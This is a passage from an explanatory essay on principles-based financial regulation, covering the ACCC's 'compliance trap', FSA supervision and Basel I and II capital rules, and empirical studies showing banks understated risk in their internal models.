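The ACCC made up for weak fines by putting moral pressure on firms. It publicised cases, pursued individual managers and insisted that settlements include a court order against the conduct. Firms settled most cases. The freight company TNT settled in one afternoon, after the ACCC had lowered its suggested figure from A$23 million to A$6 million. People on the company's side told Parker that bad publicity, legal costs and the distraction of managers had mattered more than the possible fine. TNT then announced that it had settled for purely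 commercial reasons and that it accepted no guilt.

Business leaders resented being treated as wrongdoers and complained to ministers. The government reappointed the ACCC's chairman, Allan Fels, for less than the usual term, and later replaced him with someone business found more acceptable. Parker calls this the compliance trap. When a regulator lacks political support for the view that an offence is morally serious, it can enforce the law gently and change little, or enforce it forcefully and provoke a campaign that weakens the regulator. The regulator can't escape the trap by improving its technique, because only politicians and the public can supply the missing support.

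Parker gave her theory a fairly hard test by choosing successful cases. If the trap affected a regulator at its most effective, it probably affects weaker ones too. Her evidence is stronger on how businesses felt than on why ministers acted, and she partly infers the link between the lobbying and the appointments. In later survey research, she reported that firms had better attitudes to compliance when they saw the ACCC as both strong and fair, but that only a minority did.

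The compliance trap can also arise under more precise rules, since the law against price-fixing was fairly definite. Black thinks principles may make it worse. Under a precise rule, a firm needs to accept only that it broke the rule, but under a principle it must also accept the regulator's view of what the principle means. Black adds that the regulator needs support from the press and its own board as well as from politicians.

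The FSA had this kind of support for protecting consumers but not for challenging large banks. Tony Blair, the prime minister, criticised financial regulators in a 2005 speech for inhibiting efficient business, as Bridget Hutter and Nigel Dodd recall in Risk&Regulation's *Financial Crisis Special* (2008), a magazine issue by researchers at the London School of Economics. In his evidence to Parliament, Turner said that politicians had been asking why the FSA was "so heavy and intrusive", not urging it to examine banks' business models more closely. Turner had an interest in sharing the blame, but Blair's speech supports his account.

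### Compliance staff who had to exercise judgement

Because the FSA was unlikely to challenge a firm's decisions, the people best placed to stop a bad one were often inside the firm. Precise rules make their job easier, because a compliance officer can show a trader the rule and refuse permission. If the officer has only a principle, the trader can offer a different interpretation, and may earn more and have more friends in senior management than the officer.

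In its 2007 paper on principles-based regulation, the FSA recognised that compliance staff would have to do less box-ticking and exercise more judgement. This could give a strong compliance department more influence, because managers would need its opinion before they acted. A weak department would get more work and harder decisions without more authority. Black calls this the internal management paradox.

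Many compliance departments appear to have been weak. In *Protecting the Brand*, a PwC survey cited by Black, 30% of financial institutions said their boards did not fully accept or understand the role of compliance, and that this was a significant obstacle. More than 40% said their systems for managing operational risk, which included legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than their systems for quantitative risks such as borrowers failing to repay. PwC sold compliance advice and so had an interest in finding a problem, but the firms were describing themselves, and few had much to gain from criticising their own boards. After the crisis, Black described risk and compliance as the "Cinderella enclaves" of large financial institutions, underpaid and overlooked in daily business and strategy.

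In the special issue of Risk&Regulation, Power agrees with Black that many compliance staff preferred clear rules to more discretion.

Citigroup's traders did not consult their compliance department. After the FSA's investigation, the bank hired more compliance staff and moved those who covered bond trading onto the trading floor. Its chief executive told employees to contact compliance, legal or risk staff directly if they were in doubt. The FSA counted these changes in the bank's favour when it set the penalty. Principle 3 had already required good controls, but it took an investigation for the bank to give compliance this much weight.

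### When breaking a principle becomes a calculated risk

A firm can't remove interpretive risk completely, so it has to decide how much to accept. In 2007, Deloitte advised clients to choose which regulatory outcomes they wanted to deliver and to weigh the risks against the costs. It warned that a firm with little appetite for compliance risk might end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook.

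Black sees a threat to ethics when firms handle compliance as a form of risk management. Principles are supposed to make people ask what would be fair or honest, but under this approach non-compliance becomes an option. Managers may ask "are we likely to be able to get away with it?" instead of whether something is right.

Departments can also pass responsibility to one another. Compliance staff often say that they only advise and that "the business" owns the risk, and the business can reply that it took advice. Black cites the legal scholar Milton Regan, who argued that this can leave nobody taking responsibility.

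Some risk-based compliance is harmless and even necessary. The FSA itself told firms to take a risk-based approach to monitoring their sales advisers. A firm that checks its riskiest advisers most often is deciding where to look for breaches, which is different from deciding that some breaches are worth committing. The danger is that firms describe both decisions in the same vocabulary and may put them in the same report to the board.

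The clearest example of the second kind of decision comes from Parker's interviews. Robert Wilson, who ran an Australian company that made electrical transformers, told her that he had knowingly broken the law by joining a cartel. He wanted to keep his factory open after cutting its workforce from 350 to 190, which is a more sympathetic motive than simple greed, and he co-operated fully once the ACCC contacted him. But he had compared the penalty with the benefits, and the fines, then around A$100,000, were too small to stop him. He found them "unquestionably palatable" in the circumstances.

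Wilson understood the rule he broke, so the example does not show that principles cause this kind of reasoning. Black accepts that the tension between ethics and risk management also exists under detailed rules, and says it is unclear whether principles make it worse. They might, because a firm can tell itself that a doubtful practice is only a different interpretation of a principle. Higher fines would change a calculation like Wilson's, but they also strengthen firms' demand for detailed rules if firms can't predict what will bring a fine.

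### Three kinds of trust

Black's final paradox is that principles-based regulation can build trust between firms and their regulator but can't work unless some trust already exists. Suppose a bank is unsure whether one of its practices breaches a principle. It will raise the question with the regulator only if it expects a reasonable response. If it keeps quiet and the regulator finds out later, the regulator will be less inclined to be lenient with the next bank, which then has even more reason to keep quiet.

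Trust, which Black generally discusses as a single thing, involves at least three beliefs. The regulator must believe that the firm is honest and that it is competent, meaning that its managers understand what they are doing. The firm must believe that the regulator is predictable and will not later punish conduct it now tolerates.

In 2005 Hector Sants, who then ran the FSA's wholesale business, defended the Citigroup penalty by calling firms' adherence to the FSA's principles fundamental, according to MPA's *FSA fines Citigroup £13.9 million*. In a speech in March 2009, as the FSA's chief executive, he said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", as reported in Professional Adviser's *FSA admits weakness of 'principles-based' regulation*. The remark became famous and seemed to blame dishonesty, but a longer extract in *FSA to move away from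 principles-based regulation* (2009) shows that he had just said he still believed most people in the market were decent. If he was right about that, a shortage of honest people can't be the main reason the approach failed.

The evidence for a failure of competence is stronger. Hutter and Dodd write that even boards and senior managers failed to understand the risks their own staff were taking. Black found serious flaws in risk management at all the large institutions. Before the crisis, the FSA treated the approval of people for senior posts largely as an administrative exercise. It searched for criminal convictions, including driving offences, but paid little attention to whether candidates could do the job.

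This mistake is easy to make, because an honest but incompetent manager can be very reassuring. A supervisor who asks such a manager whether the bank is safe will get a sincere answer, and being good at spotting lies won't help the supervisor see that it is wrong. Citigroup's traders made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. The FSA found that they had no scientific basis for estimating how many orders would fail, but did not find that they had lied about it.

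Predictability failed in a different way. Firms that sold to the public had to guess the FSA's expectations from speeches and case studies, and bond traders could not tell from the Citigroup decision which trades were acceptable. But large banks could predict quite accurately that the FSA would leave their business strategies alone, which gave them confidence in the regulator but no reason to be careful. After the crisis, Sants tried to make firms afraid again, saying that people should be "very frightened of the FSA", according to the law firm Katten's *FSA chief executive signals regulatory sea change*. Fear may make firms behave better, but it also makes them less likely to tell the regulator about their doubts.

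### Whether checking can replace trust

Late in 2008, Black wrote in Risk&Regulation that the trust on which principles-based regulation depended had gone and would be very hard to revive. The obvious alternative is for the regulator to verify more of what firms tell it. In the same 2009 speech, Sants said the FSA would make better use of its resources by visiting branches and sending staff to pose as customers than by reviewing information that firms' managers had compiled.

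This works when the regulator can observe the result for itself. It can send someone posing as a customer to find out whether a salesperson gives bad advice, but to judge whether a bank would survive a fall in house prices, it needs the bank's data and probably the help of the people who work with that data. Jeanette Hofmann, another contributor to Risk&Regulation, points out that regulated firms typically control the information and expertise that outside oversight requires, so regulators depend to some extent on the firms' co-operation.

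Inspection is a better substitute for trust in a firm's honesty than for trust in its competence. An inspector can compare a bank's statements with its records without knowing much about banking, but to find an honest mistake, the inspector must understand the issue at least as well as the bank does. Inspection also doesn't make the regulator more predictable, and may make it less so if inspectors reach different conclusions.

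A regulator can hire experts or require firms to pay for independent audits, as the ACCC did with companies' compliance programmes, but it must then trust the auditors. Black quotes Robert Rosen, a legal scholar who studied Enron, on the conflict of interest that arises when auditors "sell risky compliance" to the companies they are supposed to check.

Documenting compliance also takes time. Power contrasts this work with imagining how a business might go wrong. He mentions a suggestion that firms spend twenty hours on the first for every hour on the second, though he says the figure needs further investigation. A regulator that replaces trust with demands for documents could worsen that imbalance, so that a bank records its strategy thoroughly but nobody questions it.

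Black argues that detailed rules do not remove most of these problems, even though they require less judgement from everyone. Critics accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement even though their rules were detailed. After the insurer HIH collapsed, Australia's financial regulator became tougher without any change in the law. Extensive research on firms' internal compliance systems has not treated the form of the rules as a factor in whether those systems work. Firms subject to detailed rules also weigh the cost of a breach against its benefits, as Wilson did.

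This evidence shows that detailed rules are not enough, but they may still make a difference. Black herself says that precise rules make it easier for officials to persuade sceptical firms and for compliance staff to refuse a request. The emergency limit on MTS would have prevented Citigroup's sale in the form it took, and even a weak compliance department could have applied it. But MTS introduced the limit only after the sale had shown that it was needed.

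## How banks' own models set their capital requirements

After the Citigroup sale, MTS briefly replaced judgement with a numerical rule. Capital regulation had been moving in the opposite direction since 1988, when regulators started with a short list of fixed percentages. Over the next sixteen years, they let large banks replace many of these percentages with their own estimates. Banks put these estimates into exact formulas, so they could report their requirements to a decimal place even when the inputs were partly a matter of opinion.

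### Fixed weights under Basel I

The central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agree on common standards and then put them into their own countries' rules. Their first agreement on capital, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), became known as Basel I. The Committee wanted to make international banks safer and to reduce the competitive advantage of banks whose home countries required less capital.

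Under Basel I, a bank sorted its assets into categories and multiplied each by a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. It then had to hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so £100 of lending required £8 of capital. A residential mortgage had a weight of 50%, so £100 of mortgage lending required £4. Up to half of this capital could consist of weaker items, such as some kinds of long-term debt, instead of shareholders' money.

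The Committee preferred risk weights to a plain ratio of capital to assets, partly because a plain ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets. But it admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements". A loan to a thriving company needed as much capital as a loan to one close to failure. The weights also dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would not repay, and took little account of trading losses.

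### How banks won the right to use their own models

In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard method for calculating capital against market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank's trading positions. Banks objected that their own models were far more accurate, that the standard method gave them too little credit for diversifying, and that running two systems would be expensive.

In 1994 the Basel Committee tested the models by asking fifteen banks to measure the risk of the same portfolio of about 350 positions. Their answers differed widely. Some banks had misunderstood the portfolio, and some had cruder ways of handling options, but even after the Committee allowed for this, only slightly more than half of the answers were reasonably close together. The Committee's *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995) nevertheless described the results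 as "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead.

This was a generous reading. The Committee could trace much of the disagreement to particular choices, such as whether a bank used a few months or several years of past prices, and could narrow the differences by restricting those choices. But the exercise only showed how far the banks agreed with one another, not whether they were right.

### Value at risk

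Most of the models calculated value at risk, the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. In one common method, the bank calculates how much its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of, say, the past year, then finds the loss that only 1% of days exceeded. With 250 trading days in a year, this is roughly the third-worst day, so the result depends on two or three bad days.

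The final rules came in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996). Banks could choose their own modelling method, but had to follow these settings:

- The model must estimate the loss that the bank has only a 1% chance of exceeding.
- It must assume that the bank is stuck with its positions for ten trading days.
- It must use at least one year of past prices.
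- The bank must hold capital equal to the previous day's value at risk or three times the average of the last sixty days, whichever is higher.

Suppose a bank's one-day value at risk is steady at £10 million. For most positions, the bank could convert this to a ten-day figure by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives £31.6 million. Multiplying that by three gives a capital requirement of about £95 million.

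Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee refused to lower it because extreme price movements happen more often than many models assumed, and the past isn't always a good guide to the future.

The Committee did give way on how banks combined different risks. In 1995 it had wanted them to calculate separate figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities and add them up, as if the worst would happen in all four markets at once. The 1996 rules let a bank use past correlations between these markets if its supervisor was satisfied with how it measured them. For example, four risks of £10 million add up to £40 million, but the combined figure is £20 million if the risks are unrelated and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

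Supervisors had to approve each model but weren't expected to rebuild it, which made this a very technical form of meta-regulation. The Basel Committee said outside reviewers should look mainly at whether the bank's internal checks and documentation were adequate. *Use of Internal Models to Calculate Capital Requirements*, an annex to a 2006 European Union directive, required a bank to have a risk-control unit that both designed its risk-management system and validated the model.

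### Counting the days when losses exceeded the limit

Supervisors had one direct test of whether a trading model was right. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank counted how many times in the last 250 trading days it had lost more than its one-day value at risk. Four or fewer such losses put the bank in the green zone, and its multiplier stayed at three. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor would normally raise the multiplier by 0.4 to 0.85 unless the bank could show that its model was sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, and the multiplier rose to four. For the bank in the example above, a multiplier of four would increase the requirement from £95 million to about £126 million.

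A correct model should produce 2.5 such days on average. Now suppose that a model understates their frequency by half, so that losses exceed the limit on 2% of days instead of 1%. The bank should expect five bad days, which would put it in the yellow zone. But the actual number depends on luck, and the bank will have four or fewer about 44% of the time. The Committee published the probabilities for several kinds of model:

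| Share of days on which losses really exceed the limit | Expected number in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% |

The Committee knew that the test was weak and explained why it couldn't easily be stricter. A correct model fails about 11% of the time, and a lower threshold would penalize more banks for bad luck. The test is also good at catching gross errors, as the last row shows. If trading results follow a normal distribution and a bank has twice as many bad days as its model predicts, the model's limit is only about 12% too low, which the multiplier of three easily covers.

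A bigger problem is that all 250 days come from the same recent period. If markets stay calm, a model that would fail badly in a crisis can pass year after year. The count also treats a loss just over the limit the same as one ten times larger, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger one. When markets suddenly become turbulent, losses may exceed even a correct model's limit several times for a single reason, so the Committee allowed supervisors some leniency. That is fair to the bank, but it makes the test hardest to interpret when it finally provides useful evidence.

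### The formula for loans

Basel II, which the Committee agreed in June 2004, extended the use of banks' own estimates from trading to lending. Banks that didn't want to use their own estimates, or couldn't get permission, could use a revised set of fixed weights, with 35% for mortgages. The others used the internal ratings-based approach, in which they entered estimates about their borrowers into the Committee's formula. For company loans, a bank could start by estimating only how likely borrowers were to default. For mortgages and other loans to the public, it had to estimate all the main inputs itself.

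For a mortgage that isn't in default, the formula is:

**K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD**

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **K** is the capital requirement as a share of the loan.
- **PD**, the probability of default, is the share of similar borrowers who default in an average year. The bank estimates it.
- **LGD**, loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults. The bank estimates it for an economic downturn.
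- **R** is the correlation, which measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the general state of the economy. The Committee set it at 0.15 for mortgages.
- **N** converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution.
- **G** does the reverse and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. G(0.999) is about 3.09.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula. A borrower defaults when the value of what they own falls below what they owe. Some of the causes are personal, such as a divorce, and these roughly cancel out across a large enough set of small loans. The state of the economy affects every borrower, so its effect does not cancel out. The formula takes the default rate in an average year and estimates what it would be in a downturn so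 bad that it should happen only once in a thousand years. The bank then needs enough capital to survive the resulting losses, minus the ordinary losses it should already cover from its income and provisions.

The bank multiplies K by 12.5 to find the risk weight. Since 12.5 is one divided by 8%, applying the 8% requirement to the weighted loan gives K again. The risk weight lets the bank add its mortgages to its other assets.

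### A worked example

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages, expects 1% of its borrowers to default in an average year, and expects to lose 20% of the loan on each default.

- G(0.01) is −2.33, so a borrower defaults if their fortunes fall 2.33 standard deviations below average.
- The severe downturn contributes √0.15 × 3.09, or 1.20. Adding this to −2.33 gives −1.13.
- Dividing by √0.85 gives −1.23, and N converts this into a default rate of 11.0%.
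- Losing 20% on those loans costs 2.2% of the book. Subtracting the ordinary annual loss of 0.2% leaves a capital requirement of 2.0%, or £2.0 billion.

If the bank instead estimates that 0.5% of borrowers will default, the default rate in the severe downturn falls to 6.7%. Losses are then 1.35% of the book, and subtracting 0.1% leaves 1.25%, or £1.25 billion. The table below compares these results with the fixed weights.

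| Method | Risk weight | Capital on £100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | 50% | £4.0 billion |
| Basel II, fixed weight | 35% | £2.8 billion |
| Basel II, own estimates, 1% default | 25.1% | £2.0 billion |
| Basel II, own estimates, 0.5% default | 15.6% | £1.25 billion |

With the lowest of these requirements, the bank could lend £80 for every £1 of capital, compared with £25 under Basel I. If it also cut its estimate of the loss on each default from 20% to 10%, its requirement would halve again, to about £0.62 billion.

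A small error in the estimates can therefore leave a bank well short of capital. Suppose the bank reports 0.5% when the correct figure is 1%. In the severe downturn it loses £2.2 billion but has only about £1.35 billion to cover the loss, including the money set aside for ordinary losses. Under the formula, losses large enough to wipe out its capital would occur about once in 140 years instead of once in a thousand.

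Two safeguards made the actual reductions smaller. The Bank for International Settlements' *The First Pillar*, the part of Basel II on minimum capital, provided for a scaling factor, then estimated at 1.06, which would raise the two requirements to about £2.1 billion and £1.3 billion. It also limited how quickly capital could fall. A bank that adopted the mortgage formula at the end of 2006 had to hold at least 95% of roughly what Basel I required in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. A bank holding only these mortgages would still have needed about £3.8 billion in 2007 and £3.6 billion in 2008. Basel II's loan formula therefore can't have caused much of the shortage of capital with which banks entered the crisis, although the trading models had been in use for about a decade by then.

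### Why regulators let banks do this

The best argument for using banks' estimates is that banks know more about their own risks than regulators do. A mortgage lender has years of records on who paid late and who stopped paying, and a trading bank knows its positions every evening. Ford adds that many modern financial products were so complex that regulators couldn't assess the risks alone.

Banks' estimates can also distinguish between loans that fixed weights treat as identical. Basel I required £8 of capital for a £100 company loan, whether its chance of default was 0.1% or 5%. Under Basel II's formula for company loans, the safer loan needs about £2.40 and the riskier one about £12, assuming a loss of 45% on default and two and a half years to run.

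A capital requirement that follows risk more closely also reduces regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank rearranges its business to lower its requirement without lowering its risk. If both loans need £8 of capital, the bank has a reason to sell the safer one, which earns less interest, and keep the riskier one. Its requirement per pound lent stays the same, but its loans are riskier overall.

The Committee also hoped that models would improve risk management, because banks would have to collect good data to calculate their capital. It therefore wanted to encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods. BIS states that the scaling factor should keep total capital at roughly the existing level while preserving incentives to adopt these methods. In practice, the incentive was a lower capital requirement, much as the FSA offered lighter treatment to well-managed firms.

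These arguments assume that a bank will use its knowledge to produce an honest estimate, but the Basel Committee observed that banks have an incentive to minimise their capital. To address this conflict, Basel II required banks to use their estimates in running the business and forbade them to choose between rating systems to get a lower requirement. Even a bank's plan for introducing the models was not supposed to be "motivated by a desire" to minimise its capital charge. A supervisor could hardly verify a bank's motives, especially when the method that gave the lower requirement might also be the more accurate one.

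Supervisors also had to judge whether a bank's estimates were good enough. The rules required a "meaningful differentiation of risk" and "reasonably accurate and consistent" estimates, and the Committee said it did not intend to dictate in detail how banks managed risk. Ford describes Basel II as essentially principles-based, and she is right about the part that mattered most. The capital formula was as precise as any bright-line rule, but the standards for the numbers that went into it were principles. Ford argues that regulators relied on banks' self-interest, competence and understanding of their own business, and that this trust was misplaced. In 2004 the US securities regulator extended much the same trust to the largest investment banks.

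### What a calm history leaves out

A bank's knowledge is also least useful for predicting the events that capital is mainly meant to protect against, such as a fall of a fifth in house prices across the country. The bank knows far more than its supervisor about whether a particular borrower is likely to miss a payment, but not necessarily about whether such a fall is coming.

Having more borrowers doesn't solve this problem, because a lender with a million mortgages and five years of records still has data on only five years of economic conditions. Basel II normally required at least five years of data, though supervisors could initially accept two. A British bank preparing its estimates in 2006 could meet either standard without including any data from the country's previous housing slump, in the early 1990s.

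Under the formula, a short record of defaults can be very misleading. If the true average default rate is 1%, the formula implies that fewer than 0.5% of borrowers will default in about 45% of years. Most years are better than average because a few terrible ones pull the average up. A bank that has seen only good years can therefore report half the true rate honestly and without miscalculating. The formula's allowance for a severe downturn doesn't correct this, because it is calculated from the bank's own estimate of the average default rate.

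The Committee recognised part of the danger. Because house prices move in very long cycles, it temporarily barred banks from estimating a loss of less than 10% on mortgage defaults. It also said it had chosen the once-in-a-thousand-years standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. For trading, it had warned in 1995 that a short history could produce "a very low measure of risk" after an unusually long stable period. It considered making banks calculate value at risk over both a long and a short period and use the higher figure, but dropped the idea in 1996 because it thought the costs generally outweighed the benefits. Banks still needed only one year of data, which could easily all come from a calm period. If prices then became three times as volatile, the multiplier of three would only offset the underestimate and leave no extra margin.

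### When borrowers and banks move together

The Basel Committee set the correlation in the loan formula, but based it partly on the banks' own estimates. The Committee explains that it worked backwards from large banks' calculations of how much capital they needed and supervisors' records of past losses, looking for correlations that would make the formula produce similar results. If the banks had underestimated how many borrowers would default together, some of that error could have passed into the Committee's correlation.

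The correlation has a large effect on the capital requirement. If the right correlation for the mortgages in the example were 0.30 instead of 0.15, the default rate in the severe downturn would be about 22%, and the bank would need £4.3 billion of capital instead of £2.0 billion. That is slightly more than Basel I required, even though the bank's own estimates haven't changed.

The formula also set the capital for each loan without regard to what else the bank owned. The Committee chose this approach because most banks and supervisors would have found anything more complex too difficult. It works if the bank has many small loans that are well spread out. But a bank that lent only in one city would get the same requirement as one that lent across the country. The Committee left supervisors to notice when a bank's lending was concentrated and demand more capital.

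For trading, the Committee had recent examples of correlations breaking down. During the stock market crash of 1987, the European currency crisis of 1993 and the fall in bond markets in early 1994, some prices that normally moved fairly independently moved almost exactly together, or in exactly opposite directions, for several days. A bank that had reduced its capital because its risks seemed unrelated would find them closely related in such a crisis. The Committee required banks to run stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined or historical crises, but the capital formula didn't directly use the results.

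Banks can also cause the events that their models treat as external. They calculate value at risk on the assumption that they can exit their positions within ten days without moving the price much. One bank may be able to do this, but if prices become more volatile, measured risk will rise at many banks at once, and they may all try to sell. Their sales push prices down, which raises measured risk again. In 2004, buyers disappeared quickly when Citigroup alone sold too much.

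Mortgage lending can create a slower version of the same problem. When banks lend freely, house prices rise, and borrowers who struggle to repay can sell their homes or refinance instead of defaulting. The banks record few defaults and small losses, so their models produce lower capital requirements, which lets them lend more. The boom makes all the banks less safe, even though each bank's data may be accurate and the banks may agree closely with one another.

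## What banks' models reported once capital depended on them

A bank that reports too little risk may have made an honest mistake, such as relying on data from a calm period. It may have used a reasonable method that gives a lower figure than another reasonable method. Or it may have picked the lower figure to reduce the capital it had to hold. A supervisor should respond differently in each case but can't tell from the reported number which one applies.

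Economists have therefore looked for patterns across many estimates. Honest errors shouldn't depend on how much a bank gains from them. Differences in method should put some banks above the average and others below it, whether or not they are short of capital. Strategic choices should lower estimates most where doing so saves the most capital or where supervisors are least likely to notice. Most of the loan data come from 2008 or later, after banks had begun to use their own estimates for lending, so the studies are better evidence of how banks respond to such a system than of why they entered the crisis with too little capital.

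### Many banks, one portfolio

Banks report different risks partly because they own different assets. To remove this source of difference, the Basel Committee returned after the crisis to its 1994 idea of giving many banks the same trading portfolio. Fifteen banks took part in the exercise reported in its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (January 2013). The follow-up, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (December 2013), covered 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and included more complex positions.

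In the December exercise, the standard deviation of the capital requirements for the two most diversified portfolios was between 24% and 30% of the mean. At 24%, if the average bank needed £100 million of capital and the results roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of banks would have needed less than £76 million or more than £124 million. The banks disagreed more about some individual positions, but many of these disagreements cancelled out when the Committee combined the positions.

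The Committee traced much of the variation to choices that its own rules allowed. One such choice was how many years of past prices to use, as in 1994. When the Committee recalculated value at risk using the same length of history, scaling to ten days and method of finding the 1% loss, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the daily profits and losses that banks calculated for the portfolios. Banks also differed on how much diversification reduced risk, cutting the sum of the separate risks in the broadest portfolio by anywhere from 60% to 87%. If those risks added up to £100 million, one bank would have reported £40 million and another £13 million.

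For lending, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 banks' estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. These disagreements could move an outlier's capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. Estimates varied most for governments, which rarely default, so banks have few past losses to learn from.

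These exercises show that the models were inconsistent, but they can't show that the banks' figures were too low overall. The December report did not try to judge whether any bank's choices were correct. The Committee also wanted some variety, because banks that all use the same model may all try to sell at once. A bank also has a reason to be careful when it knows its supervisor will compare its answers with other banks', so the exercises may reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

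### Two estimates for the same German company

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests what happens when an estimate starts to affect capital. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose to use internal models for lending. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. During that period, these banks estimated the probability of default for all their corporate borrowers, but the estimates affected capital only in the approved portfolios. Loans in the other portfolios kept fixed risk weights.

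A company could therefore borrow from one bank whose capital depended on its estimate and from another whose capital did not. Both banks were predicting the same event, because German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of the borrower's loans. The researchers used data from 2008 to 2012 from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

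On average, the banks reported a 1.8% probability of default for loans in approved portfolios and 2.6% for loans that still had fixed weights. But the loans in approved portfolios defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. The estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, through both a recession and a recovery, while the other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

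Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same company in the same year, to rule out the possibility that the approved portfolios contained different companies. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. For a typical company, that reduced the capital requirement from roughly €5.85–6.09 per €100 of unsecured lending to €5.19.

The approved models were also slightly better than the others at telling which companies would default, as one would expect, since supervisors had approved the best models first. But a model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them, so a supervisor who checked only the ranking would have missed the understatement.

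The gap was widest among the companies that banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues divided the model-based loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default and calculated how much capital each group would have needed if banks had used the actual default rates:

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, reported | Capital per €100, actual |
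|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

This pattern fits a strategic explanation, because under the Basel formula a small cut in a low estimate saves more capital than the same cut in a high one. But accidental errors would also produce some of the pattern, because sorting loans by their estimates puts many of the underestimates in the lowest group and many of the overestimates in the highest. Random errors alone, however, should have made the estimates in the highest group too high, and they were slightly too low.

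In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The safest-looking group accounted for €24.4 billion of this. The total may be somewhat too large, because the formula is meant to use the default rate in an average year and the period included a severe recession. But the recession can't explain the whole gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were not too low.

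### Whether the banks knew

Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. The average interest rate was 8.8% on loans in approved portfolios and 7.9% on the others. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company, and they conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk but left it out of their reports. Supervisors couldn't have made this comparison because they did not see the interest rates.

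This is suggestive, but the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments. They could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations, compared with almost 238,000 for model-based loans overall. The loans may also have differed in ways the register didn't record.

Competition could produce low estimates without any deception. Suppose three banks honestly assess a company, and one happens to be too optimistic. That bank is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so its estimate is the one that enters the register. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may have played a part. But a bank that wins a customer through optimism should usually charge less than its rivals, and these banks charged more.

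They also considered whether supervisors had caused the problem by holding banks rigidly to approved models while loan officers remained free to adjust interest rates. If so, banks with more freedom in their modelling should have done better. Banks that estimated both the probability of default and the size of the loss had more freedom than those that estimated only the probability. The banks with more freedom had lower risk weights and higher losses, which counts against rigidity as the cause, but the comparison was too imprecise to settle the matter.

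By 2010, banks' estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Loans with fixed weights showed no such change. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to the model-based approach. A supervisor would probably have noticed such a drop.

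A bank couldn't alter an approved model without permission, but some of the model's inputs were matters of opinion, such as the quality of a company's management. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record bad news of this kind once it raised their capital requirements. They did not observe anyone leaving out bad news. They say their paper is not about fraud or explicit manipulation, and a loan officer may give a borrower the benefit of the doubt without thinking of it as manipulation.

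Of all the studies of banks' models, this one comes closest to separating the three causes. It compares estimates with actual defaults, which the Basel exercises could not do, and banks that were predicting the same event but had different amounts to gain. Ordinary error and differences in method can't easily explain the results. The results less clearly separate a deliberate decision from a habit that formed because nobody had a reason to correct it. The study covers only large corporate loans in one country, and mortgages might have been different.

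### Banks that were short of capital

If banks understate risk to reduce the capital they must hold, those with the least capital to spare should do it most. In Germany, banks with less capital did report lower probabilities of default for the same company. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found the same pattern in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, using data on 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Fifteen very large banks had to give regulators their estimates for each loan every quarter, and Plosser and Santos compared each estimate with the median for that loan.

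Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report less risk. The estimated probability of default could differ by as much as one percentage point between a bank with little capital and one with plenty, when the median estimate was only 0.7%. For a typical loan, this could change the capital required by a third. Low estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so if banks had differed in their estimates for reasons unrelated to capital, those reporting the least risk should have had higher capital ratios than the rest, not lower.

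Plosser and Santos found that the same bank tended to report less risk when it had less capital, so lasting differences in boldness between banks can't explain the pattern. The pattern was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The risk estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, though a bank that sincerely saw less risk should have set its rates to match.

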